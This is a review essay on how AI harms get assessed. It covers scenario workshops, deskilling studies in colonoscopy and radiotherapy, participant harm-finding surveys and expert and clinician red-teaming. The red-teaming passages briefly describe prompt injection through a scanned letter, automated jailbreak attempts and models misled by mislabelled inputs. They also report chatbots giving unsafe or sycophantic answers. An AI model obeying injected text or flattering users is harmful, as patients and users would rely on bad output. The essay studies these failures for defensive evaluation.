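The participants chose a realistic problem, as the researchers had watched a real dosimetrist cut back on alternatives. A story about a known problem is a sensible way to test whether people can use a new procedure. It would also count in the framework's favour if seven newcomers had independently identified the problem found in the fieldwork, but the paper gives little detail about what the facilitators told them before they wrote. An invitation to discuss the loss of expertise would have steered them towards it, much as the sample breakdowns probably steered participants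 in *Seamful XAI*.

A better test would have people write their stories before hearing about the framework. It would include stories in which quick approval is the right decision, and others in which the AI causes harm even though everyone is alert. A second group could then work on the same stories with an ordinary safety checklist.

### Participants or characters?

The paper's account of the workshops also makes it hard to tell who is speaking. Ehsan and colleagues identify people in the fieldwork by codes, such as R14 for an oncologist. In the assessment, they attribute some comments to "a physicist" or "a developer", but others to Dr Perez, Ben, Dr Chen, Evan and Priya, who are also characters in the stories.

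For example, Dr Perez admits, "I was clicking through plans like email." This is a confession about real patients' treatment if Dr Perez is a pseudonym for an oncologist in the room, but only dialogue if she is a character. Ben likewise recognises a pattern of instant approvals "in his own logs", which may not exist. The researchers state that all names in the paper are pseudonyms, but that doesn't establish whether Dr Perez and Ben are participants or characters, and participants may sometimes have spoken in character.

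The confusion matters most at the end of the hospital story, where Dr Perez says, "I feel like a doctor again, not a rubber stamper." The paper places this line under "envisioned outcomes", but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a result. Using codes for participants and names for characters would have prevented this. The paper also quotes physicists P13 and P14, although its list of participants stops at P12.

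### The researchers' case

Ehsan and colleagues recruited newcomers so that the people who had helped build the framework would not be judging their own work. This was better than asking the original participants, but the same researchers both developed the framework and reported on its assessment. The software workshop showed that the framework made sense outside radiation treatment, which the researchers call "preliminary cross-domain transfer".

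Their best argument is that the problem had not shown up in the usual figures on speed and quality. A hospital that plans faster and produces better plans has no obvious reason to test whether its staff can still work unaided, and the question came up only because clinicians complained.

They also call for later studies to measure how fast skills decline and recover, and for trials comparing teams that use the framework with teams that don't. Their own study did neither. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that they "demonstrated how to build sociotechnical immunity", their term for the ability to sense, contain and recover from hidden harm. Their participants only made a plan for building it.

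### A study that measured performance

Ehsan and colleagues cite a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, as evidence that professionals are losing skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured these doctors' adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

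In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The system was on for some dates and off for others as part of a larger trial. The researchers could therefore compare the same doctors' work without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, each having done more than 2,000 examinations.

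Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for examination.

The interval allows for chance, but not for other changes at the centres. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose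 a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, added that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the adjustment missed, and that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

One of the study's figures also suggests that something besides lost skill affected detection rates. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when the AI was on, compared with 28.4% when they worked unaided before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But a busier clinic or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without the AI after its introduction. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be chance.

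In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but preferred to call it "skill reallocation", because doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the examination. Like the cancer clinicians, they recommended regular practice without AI. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

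A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

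The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also can't rule out a loss among experienced doctors, because its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

A detection rate is only an indirect measure of what patients care about. The Polish doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often after the AI was introduced as before. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in *Endoscopy*, argues that finding more tiny adenomas with AI may do little to prevent cancer. Still, critics could argue about workload, patients and the choice of measure because the researchers had published figures for each, whereas the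 outcomes envisioned in the hospital workshop come with no comparable figures to check.

A randomised trial has measured an effect related to the billing story. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with an especially large gap on questions about finding errors. The trial is stronger evidence than a story about Evan, but it concerns failing to learn something new rather than losing an existing skill.

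None of these studies tested a remedy. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian research, told the magazine in June 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now". A hospital could test the framework by having dosimetrists plan a set of cases without AI, then repeating the exercise some months later in clinics with and without the framework. It would have to hold the first round before installing the tool, because RadPlan's users began to speak of rusting intuition in about the third month, when it was too late to record how well they had planned before.

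## Which harms do participants find, and which do they miss?

People tend to notice the harms they could experience themselves. They often miss harms that begin before a product reaches them, such as a developer's misuse of private data, and harms they can't see in any single use of the product, such as the electricity it consumes.

Few workshops with affected professionals have compared what different people notice, so much of the evidence comes from members of the public and software developers. In some studies, the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves. Nearly all the studies count harms that people imagined, some of which may never happen.

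### Three groups write about AI in the news

In August and September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked people in the European Union to write a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, in which generative AI harms the news environment. They received 156 stories and discarded 20 that were off topic and 17 that an AI had probably written. They then compared the remaining 119, of which 35 were by news consumers, 43 by information technology workers and 41 by "content creators". The content creators had all worked in journalism, marketing or creative writing, so some may never have worked in a newsroom.

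The researchers sorted the harms into ten themes: well-being, labour, autonomy, legal rights, media quality, security, trustworthiness, politics, social cohesion and education. Nearly every story described a decline in the quality of news, such as unchecked errors or sensational headlines. Job losses, fake news and political polarisation were common in all three groups.

News consumers wrote more than the other groups about well-being, including addiction and harassment with faked images, and about no longer knowing what to believe. Content creators focused on the quality of journalism. Kieslich and colleagues describe security as the developers' theme, but their quoted example, about a hacked radio station, comes from a news consumer.

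The researchers conclude that each group draws attention to different harms, so an assessment should include several kinds of people. Their table supports this only modestly. It lists 16 ways AI might damage the quality of news. Content creators mentioned 12 of them, developers 11 and news consumers 7. Only two appeared solely in the content creators' stories: a blurred line between journalism and advertising, and AI whose output nobody can explain. The table doesn't show how many stories mentioned each harm, so either could come from a single writer.

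The instructions probably caused some of the differences too. Each group had to choose a main character from its own ranks, and a story about a newspaper reader will naturally focus on how the reader feels. Everyone also received an information sheet that listed inaccuracy, missing attribution and bias as limitations of generative AI, which probably helps explain why all three groups raised inaccurate and biased news.

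None of the 119 stories mentioned AI's environmental impact, which expert lists of harms often include. Kieslich and colleagues accept that their task, which was about news, may have steered people away from it.

The groups also differed on whether a legal duty to label AI-generated content would have changed the story. Among content creators, 29% thought it would have no effect, compared with 18% of developers and 15% of news consumers. Content creators may know better from their work how easily others would ignore such a rule, but with about 40 people in each group, the gap could also be due to chance.

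### Harms that users don't see

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, chose the failures in advance and tested whether people thought of them. They wrote 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, many based on real incidents. The scenarios covered 12 failure modes, which are recurring ways that a system, or the people and rules around it, breaks down and may cause harm.

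Each of 960 people in the United States read one scenario. About half read only what someone was using Waso for and had to say what might go wrong. The rest also read what went wrong and had to name a possible consequence.

Of the people who had to guess, 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned hallucination, in which an AI states something false as fact. They rarely mentioned malicious use or developers' improper collection and use of data, although both are common in published reports of AI incidents.

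In one scenario, a bored user asks Waso for the addresses of fun places nearby. Of about 20 people who saw only this request, eight mentioned wasted time, four mentioned physical injury, and fewer than a fifth mentioned the disclosure of personal information. Another 20 or so also read that Waso's answer included a real person's name, email address and phone number, and ten of them named that disclosure as a harm. So people could recognise this harm when they saw it, but most did not think of it unprompted.

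Li and colleagues argue that people name much the same risks whether or not they know about the failure, because they can tell from the use itself what could go wrong. This seems right for a request for a nut-free recipe, where the danger is obvious, but it doesn't hold for the three scenarios about data collection, where the risks people named most often changed completely once they had read about the failure. An organiser who wants a group of nurses or teachers to consider where a system gets its data will probably have to raise the subject.

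Li and colleagues acknowledge that the low rate for malicious use is partly due to the study's design. Most of the scenarios put the reader in the role of the user, and people don't readily imagine themselves as malicious. The participants were also unusually familiar with the technology, as 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a national survey. The few participants who used no generative AI mentioned data problems more often, and one described the technology as built on theft and plagiarism. If a workshop recruits only keen users, that objection may not come up.

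Asking about harms directly can fill some of these gaps. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people in the United States to pick a use for AI and describe the harms that might follow if it failed, if someone misused it, and if nobody ever developed it. Their answers included harms missing from the experts' lists, such as loss of trust in institutions. The effects people expected from not developing the AI were also more closely related to their final verdicts than the effects they expected from developing it.

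Scenario assessments seldom cover what happens without the system. In the invented example of the discharge summaries, only an agency nurse pointed out that tired doctors already make the same mistake by hand, and the group might easily have included nobody who would say so.

Scenarios can also miss environmental harm. Before showing participants any scenarios, Li and colleagues asked about AI's impact in general, and 11.6% mentioned environmental harm. The researchers then left AI's resource demands out of the scenarios because they don't tend to show up in a single conversation with a chatbot. For the same reason, a story about one patient or one newspaper article misses any harm that builds up over millions of uses.

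But the scenarios also brought out physical, financial and legal risks that people had seldom mentioned when answering the general questions. So it makes sense to ask a general question first and have people write their stories afterwards.

### What child-protection practitioners noticed

Professionals who know the people using an AI system can find faults in an answer that looks harmless. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American social workers, therapists, psychologists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people.

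The researchers used an AI agent to draft messages that a child in trouble might send, drawing on documented cases of abuse, neglect and online harm. They sent 12 of these messages to real chatbots and kept two contrasting replies to each. Each practitioner read two or three of the messages and judged whether each reply would leave the child better or worse off.

In one case, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and one chatbot suggested gifts and ignored the ages. A test that scans replies for violent, sexual or hateful content would not flag this reply. In another case, a chatbot told a child without enough food to talk to a parent. One practitioner pointed out that a parent's addiction might be why the child lacked food, and that talking to the parent could make things worse.

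Practitioners also objected to refusals, which many child-safety tests count as the safe response. One said that a child who has always heard "there's nobody you can lean on" would take a refusal as confirmation. Even a correct referral could fail because of its wording. A child who believes they are in a loving relationship is unlikely to call a sexual assault hotline, and a child who reads that school staff must report abuse may not tell them anything. Several practitioners thought the replies were too long for a frightened child to read.

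These findings are useful, and a software team would struggle to produce them from a list of banned topics. They show what can go wrong with a reply but not how often, because Cha and colleagues picked the replies for variety. The researchers also didn't run the replies through existing tests to confirm that they would pass. They infer this from what such tests look for, which is persuasive for the list of presents but less so for subtler cases.

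The practitioners were also predicting how children would react, and they sometimes disagreed. When a chatbot advised a child to talk to their mother, one practitioner thought the advice could be very dangerous and another endorsed it.

### Does a longer list mean more real harms?

Several research teams have built aids to help people think of more harms. People who use them produce longer or more varied lists, but it is much harder to tell whether the additional harms are real.

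In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used AI to write stories about people using products such as stress monitors and mental-health chatbots. People who read the stories spread their answers more evenly across 17 types of harm than people who read none. Among those who read none, 79.1% of answers concerned privacy or well-being.

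But an even spread is a questionable goal, because if stress monitors mostly harm people's privacy, a list that gives equal space to 17 types of harm is less accurate than one that focuses on privacy. The stories may also have suggested particular harms to readers. When Zhao and colleagues ran a version of the survey with language models in place of people, cultural harms rose from none of the answers without stories to 17.6% with the full story method. The models had never used a stress monitor, so experience of using one can't explain the rise.

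In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their own software on 18 people from industry, in six teams, each with an AI developer, a product manager and a designer. The developer wrote a plan for an AI system, then the manager and the designer separately looked for design choices that could cause harm. Each person worked on three systems, with a different aid for each, for about 15 minutes at a time.

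| Aid | Average number of harmful choices found | Typical likelihood of harm (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs with a standard table for listing harms | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO with a checklist for each stage of development | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO with the checklist and AI-generated characters whom the system might affect | 5.6 | 3.25 |

Two of the researchers rated the likelihood and severity of the harms without knowing which aid had produced them. They rated the harms found with AI LEGO as more likely, but no more severe. The higher likelihood ratings suggest that the reviewers were probably not padding their lists with far-fetched ideas. But the raters agreed only moderately before discussion (a weighted kappa of 0.64 for likelihood and 0.51 for severity), and likelihood ratings are educated guesses.

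Wu and colleagues analysed only the number, severity and likelihood of the harms reviewers named. Because they had adapted the systems from real incidents, they could also have counted how many reviewers named the harm that actually occurred, which would have been far better evidence than a rating. The developers had also written their plans with the same software, so the reviewers may have found more partly because the plans were clearer. One designer wanted to do more research before relying on the AI-generated characters, saying, "I don't know the truth or the priority (of the harms)".

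Workshops can also include an AI assistant. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) held ten workshops with 54 people and used an AI assistant in half of them. The groups listed benefits, risks and remedies for either a chatbot companion or a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant.

For the chatbot, groups with the assistant listed 48% more items than groups without it, but most of the additional items were benefits and remedies. They listed 96 risks against 80, a rise of 20%. For the kidney system, they listed 46 risks against 42. (The paper reports an overall increase of 22% for the kidney system, but the counts in its table give 41%, mostly because of the remedies.) The chatbot had only three groups of each kind and the kidney system only two, so one talkative group could account for differences of this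 size.

Outside raters judged the assisted groups' chatbot risks to be slightly more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and slightly more severe. They saw no clear difference in plausibility or severity for the kidney system's risks, and the researchers suspect this was because the AI lacked specialist knowledge. Newer models may not have this limitation, since they have long surpassed GPT-4.1, which the assistant ran on. The raters worked in law or AI engineering, so they may also have underrated risks that a transplant surgeon would take seriously.

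The risks participants thought of themselves were more often about institutions and long-term effects, while those the AI assistant suggested were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. Participants tended to use the assistant when they were stuck or short of time, and one said that under time pressure the group became "less critical of what the tool said".

Members of the assisted chatbot groups also ended up less anxious about the chatbot and more willing to recommend it (2.74 against 1.97 out of 5), although their groups listed more risks. Perhaps the long list of remedies reassured them, even though none had been built.

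A longer list of predicted harms is only weak evidence that a group has found more real ones. A better test would also measure the accuracy of the predictions, using a product that has been on the market for several years. Researchers would give each group a description from before the product's launch, then count how many of the later incidents the group predicted and how many of its predictions did not come true. This test would still be imperfect, because some harms go unreported and the developer may have prevented others.

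### How many participants are enough?

Usability researchers, who watch people try out a product and note where they get stuck, have a formula for the share of problems that a group will find. Suppose that each person has the same chance, p, of revealing any particular problem. The chance that one person misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that n people all miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. This gives:

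expected share found = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer, who popularised the formula in 1993, found an average p of about 0.31 in the projects they studied. At that rate, a group of seven, the size of the cancer workshop, would find about 93% of the problems. It would find a much smaller share of the problems that few people notice.

| Chance that one person notices the problem (p) | Share found by 7 people | Share found by 15 people | People needed to find 90% |
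|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 93% | 99.6% | 7 |
| 0.05 | 30% | 54% | 45 |
| 0.01 | 7% | 14% | 230 |

The survey by Li and colleagues gives rough values for p, the chance that one person thinks of a given harm, in the case of AI. If 26.7% of people think of hallucination, there is an 89% chance that at least one of seven participants will. For environmental harm, which 11.6% mentioned, the chance is 58%. A workshop should do somewhat better, because its members have an hour or more and the survey typically took seven minutes.

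These figures still overstate a real workshop's chances of finding everything, because p varies from problem to problem. Suppose a system has 100 problems, of which half are obvious, with a p of 0.61, and half are obscure, with a p of 0.01. The average is 0.31, so the formula predicts that seven people will find 93 problems. They will actually find nearly all of the 50 obvious ones and three or four of the obscure ones, or about 53 in total. For a given average, variation in p always lowers the expected share found. Researchers also overestimate the average, because they calculate it only from problems that somebody found.

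The chance of noticing a problem also depends on who is looking. The cancer workshop had seven members but only one dosimetrist, so the sample size was one for any problem that only a dosimetrist would recognise.

Group discussion also violates the formula's assumption that people find problems independently. If the first speaker mentions privacy and the other six follow, seven people may find little more than one would alone. Discussion can also help, as when a nurse's remark reminds a doctor of a case they had forgotten. The formula can't be used to predict which effect will be larger. If people write their own stories before they talk, as the nurses did in the discharge example, at least the first round is independent.

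Medical regulators face the same question when companies run human-factors tests, which check whether people can use a device safely and where they make mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users for the final test before approval. For an infusion pump that nurses and patients use differently, that means at least 15 nurses and 15 patients.

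The figure of 15 participants is based largely on a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner, a usability researcher, rather than on the formula. Faulkner recorded all the problems that 60 people had using a web-based timesheet, then repeatedly drew smaller groups from them at random. Groups of five found 85% of the problems on average, but the worst group found only 55%. Groups of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Fifteen participants therefore protect against an unlucky sample, but much less against missing rare problems. Faulkner's percentages also cover only problems that at least one of the 60 people had.

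By this standard, the cancer workshop would have needed about 60 people, 15 from each of its four professions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the guidance is for a summative test of a finished device and the workshop was mostly formative. The methods also differ, because someone who presses the wrong button on an infusion pump reveals a problem without having to think of it, while a scenario writer can include only problems that come to mind. If no one in the room knows how the developer obtained its data, inviting one engineer who does would help more on that subject than inviting eight more nurses.

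## How does the method compare with expert red-teaming?

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully or wrongly, so that its developers can find and fix its faults. Some faults come to light only this way. The name comes from war games. In the war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). Computer-security teams later borrowed the term for people who play the attacker to test an organisation's defences.

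Red-teaming gives better evidence of how a model will behave, while a scenario assessment gives a better idea of how people at work will use it. This comparison is based mostly on how people run the two methods, because no published study appears to have tried both on the same system.

### How a red-teaming exercise runs

Suppose the hospital that is considering AI discharge summaries also hires a red team. The team must first decide whether to test the model alone or the whole product, including its databases and the screen that doctors see. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft's AI red team recommend that testers start from a possible harm and work backwards to the ways someone could cause it. At the hospital, the harm might be a patient going home with the wrong list of medicines. One cause might be that the tool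 treats misleading text in a scanned letter as an instruction.

The organisers then decide what access to give testers and write instructions that say which harms to look for, what is off limits and how long the testers have. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes some campaigns in which outside experts used the product as customers would, and others in which they connected to the model directly through code. Testers with a direct connection can send thousands of requests, but they won't notice problems with the product's interface, such as a confusing button.

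The red-teamers try something, read the result and adjust their approach. They record the exact input, the output and the software version so that a developer can reproduce the fault. Someone then rates each fault, usually by how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. Developers repair the worst faults and test again, since a repair can introduce new ones. At Microsoft, the red team only finds the problems, and the product teams fix them.

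| | Expert red-teaming | Scenario assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the system fail | Work out how its use could go wrong, or whether a framework would help |
| Assumed user | Often an attacker | A colleague doing ordinary work |
| Access to the live system | Nearly always | Sometimes |
| Output | Inputs that cause failures, with severity ratings | Stories, judgements and proposed changes to software or working rules |
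| Typical blind spot | Workload, hierarchy and slow loss of skill | Deliberate misuse and behaviour that a model conceals |

Red teams assume a wider range of users than the table shows. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, and several medical red teams have excluded malicious users.

### The charge of "security theater"

By 2024, politicians and companies were presenting red-teaming as a main safeguard for AI. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found no agreement on what to test, who should test it or what to publish. Only half of the organisers had released specific examples of harmful behaviour. Some testers short of time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The researchers concluded that offering red-teaming as the answer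 to every risk came close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them.

They allowed that companies might be doing better work in private. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote partly in reply to such doubts. By October 2024 their team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. They argue that red-teamers can explore harms that nobody has yet built a test for, such as a model's ability to talk people into a scam. This is good evidence that red-teaming finds problems, but it doesn't settle the charge of theatre, because five case studies chosen by the company don't show outsiders how often a finding led to a fix.

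Red-teaming and scenario assessments should both be judged by whether the faults they find are repaired. Majumdar and colleagues say that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if nobody tracks the faults, fixes them and checks the fixes. Scenario assessments are open to the same criticism, because Kwanele made no formal changes to its chatbot during its assessment.

### How instructions shape the findings

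Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, have since tested one of the choices that the earlier survey found unsettled. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and the rest by software. Some of the instructions were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly. Others focused on a single risk, divided into categories.

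The researchers then took the instructions from five real exercises and had an AI model rewrite each set for every combination of three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm or loss of autonomy) and three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. An AI attacker used each set to make 100 attempts on each of five target models, and another AI model judged whether the attempts had worked. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced a usable result.

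| Feature of the instructions | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Names a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The average success rates at each level of detail combine opposite patterns for physical and psychological harm. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate for physical harm fell from 14.6% to 12.5%, perhaps because naming a grave danger triggers refusals. The rate for psychological harm dipped and then rose to 22.7%.

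Changing the kind of harm requested affected the success rate almost as much as changing the model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 1.24, and a typical change of model multiplied them by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

The evidence is weaker for examples and definitions than for detail, because the researchers controlled the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the original five exercises, which also differed in other ways. No people took part, and a human tester may ignore an instruction that an AI attacker would follow.

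Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". This is surely right, but it follows more from logic than from their data, since the simulations mainly measured how often attacks succeeded, and ten successes may all reveal the same fault. Their advice to publish the instructions along with the results would be just as useful for scenario assessments, because a few sample breakdowns can influence every participant's stories.

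### Who does the red-teaming, and when

Two interview studies suggest that red-teamers often work late in development and far from the people who will use the product. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described work just before release. Serious problems are expensive to fix at that point. One tester recalled that on the fifth day, the boss hinted that they should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later.

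Other interviewees had narrow tasks. One outside expert, for example, received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and tried to get a government chatbot to repeat them. Few red-teamers had user research to draw on, and they gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting.

One company consulted psychologists on its therapy chatbot, but questionnaires that work well in a clinic still often confused or annoyed people when the chatbot sent them. A scenario assessment could miss similar problems even with professionals involved.

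More than half of the interviewees had been red-teaming for less than a year, so their accounts may not describe the most experienced teams. The accounts still show how commercial pressure can limit what a red team reports.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse the prompt collections that many red teams rely on. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Nineteen worked on single messages instead of whole conversations. None had collaborated specifically on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science, although one thought specialists in the humanities and social sciences would be a natural fit.

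People who reused a collection of prompts generally adopted its definition of harm, so one researcher's idea of what matters can shape many later tests. One interviewee had chosen mostly prompts about illegal activity because these seemed the most important and straightforward. Only three of the 22 interviewees came from industry, so the study is better evidence about academic research than about practice inside AI companies.

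### Testing the model and testing the workplace

A red team can test a model thoroughly and still miss faults that arise when people use it. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine seven stages in the life of an AI system, from the first idea to its retirement, and to begin by asking whether the problem needs AI. They argue from experience in computer security and from systems theory, so it is unclear how many more faults their approach would find.

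Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that testing a model alone is not enough. A weakness in the bare model may disappear in the finished product, and the filters and databases around the model may have weaknesses of their own. But they use "system" to mean the model or application under test. A team could probe every part of the hospital's discharge software without learning that nurses on the ward cannot edit a summary or put it on hold.

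Slow changes are even harder to catch with red-teaming. A red team that spent two weeks with the cancer clinicians' planning tool might have found some bad plans, but it could not have seen a dosimetrist gradually stop drawing up alternatives.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, has the same gap. It proposes starting from the steps a user takes, including foreseeable misuse, and then combining scored tests, automated graders and expert reviewers, with red-teaming among the available tools. In one example, a clinician uses AI to draft a discharge summary. The risks listed are factual errors, missing safety warnings and a confusing layout, all of which are in the summary itself. The framework leaves the surrounding work mainly to pilots shortly before release and to monitoring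 by the hospital afterwards, although a nurse could have raised the missing hold button much earlier.

### Clinicians as red-teamers

An obvious remedy is to put clinicians on the red team. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an event at Stanford with 80 clinicians, students and technical specialists. Each table had at least one doctor and one technical expert. The organisers asked participants for difficult but realistic requests and ruled out commands that nobody would use in real care.

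The participants wrote 376 prompts, which the researchers ran on four versions of ChatGPT. Medically trained reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 answers (20.1%) inappropriate because they were unsafe, inaccurate, biased or in breach of privacy. Some faults appeared only when the request was indirect. ChatGPT correctly said that a doctor should not leave a patient's health information in a public place. But when a doctor asked for a letter that contained a diagnosis and would be left in the lobby of the patient's office, ChatGPT drafted it without a warning.

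The participants had set out to expose faults, so the 20.1% is not an error rate for normal use. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figure is also a poor guide to current ones. A more lasting lesson is that an update can make some answers worse. For 81 of the prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate answer and at least one newer version did not.

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that comes closer to a scenario assessment. Its 46 participants, 18 of them with a clinical background, worked in 12 groups. A clinician in each group described their normal work, and the group thought of ways a chatbot might help. The groups then spent about two hours testing requests on four live models, assuming that the user meant well.

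The groups reported 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. In one case, a model playing the part of a joint-replacement surgeon recommended a knee replacement for a woman whose pain probably had another cause. Another group gave a model the same X-ray twice, labelled "before" and "after" surgery, and the model described a clear improvement. No surgeon acting in good faith would mislabel an X-ray this way on purpose, but a filing mistake could have the same effect.

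When the researchers repeated the prompts two to four months later, many of the failures did not recur, sometimes even on the model that had first produced them. The groups had also focused on recording failures rather than successes, so nobody could work out how common the failures were.

The researchers sorted the faults into ten categories, including invented facts, vague advice and telling users what they want to hear. All ten describe the model's answer rather than what a hurried colleague might do with it, although the clinicians must have been familiar with working in a hurry. Recruiting clinicians made the requests more realistic, but the organisers had asked them to report harmful responses, so the task still directed their attention to the model.

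*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of how well medical language models handle misleading or hostile input, and found that only 11 used requests a clinician might plausibly make. The most common problem in the others was deliberate deception that would not arise in patient care.

Involving an expert seems to have helped, but not enough. According to the review's table, 8 of the 19 studies with an expert in the relevant field used plausible requests throughout, compared with 3 of the 14 without one. Implausible requests can still be worth testing, since hospitals have to deal with fraud and computer crime, but testing them shouldn't replace testing ordinary care.

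Questions that aren't designed to trick a chatbot can still reveal serious faults. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports a physician-led test of four public chatbots on 222 questions of the kind patients ask. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

Automation now allows much larger red-teaming exercises. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* tested 15 models for robustness, privacy and bias, using software agents that open with a plausible medical request and change their approach after each reply. It checked separately for false statements. The agents can keep trying for longer than a clinician could, but these tests again assess only the model's responses.

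### Violet teaming

Violet teaming tries to combine finding risks with designing responses to them. It brings together a red team's attacks and a blue team's defenses, and adds questions about the people and institutions around the technology. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe was the first workshop to put the idea into practice. The workshop examined a hypothetical AI capability for biosurveillance, the monitoring of samples from people and the environment for signs of disease.

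Groups of four or five brought together researchers in the field, technology developers, security specialists and people who run or advise on government programmes. They followed the same capability through three sessions of about an hour:

1. As government advisers, they chose the capability that would help most.
2. As a well-funded group planning an attack, they decided whether the capability would be of any use to them.
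3. As officials, they planned how to introduce it while dealing with the risks they had just found.

Many experts worry that AI tools for biology could help people design dangerous organisms. The groups concluded that this particular capability would help little with that and would complicate an attacker's work. They worried more that someone might tamper with the system to create false alarms, which could distract from a real attack or destroy trust in the warnings. Their responses included changes to policy and working practice as well as technical safeguards.

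Batalis and colleagues also found that people spoke more freely about misuse when they knew a session on solutions would follow. This is useful for a hospital or company whose staff hesitate to criticise a project in front of its managers.

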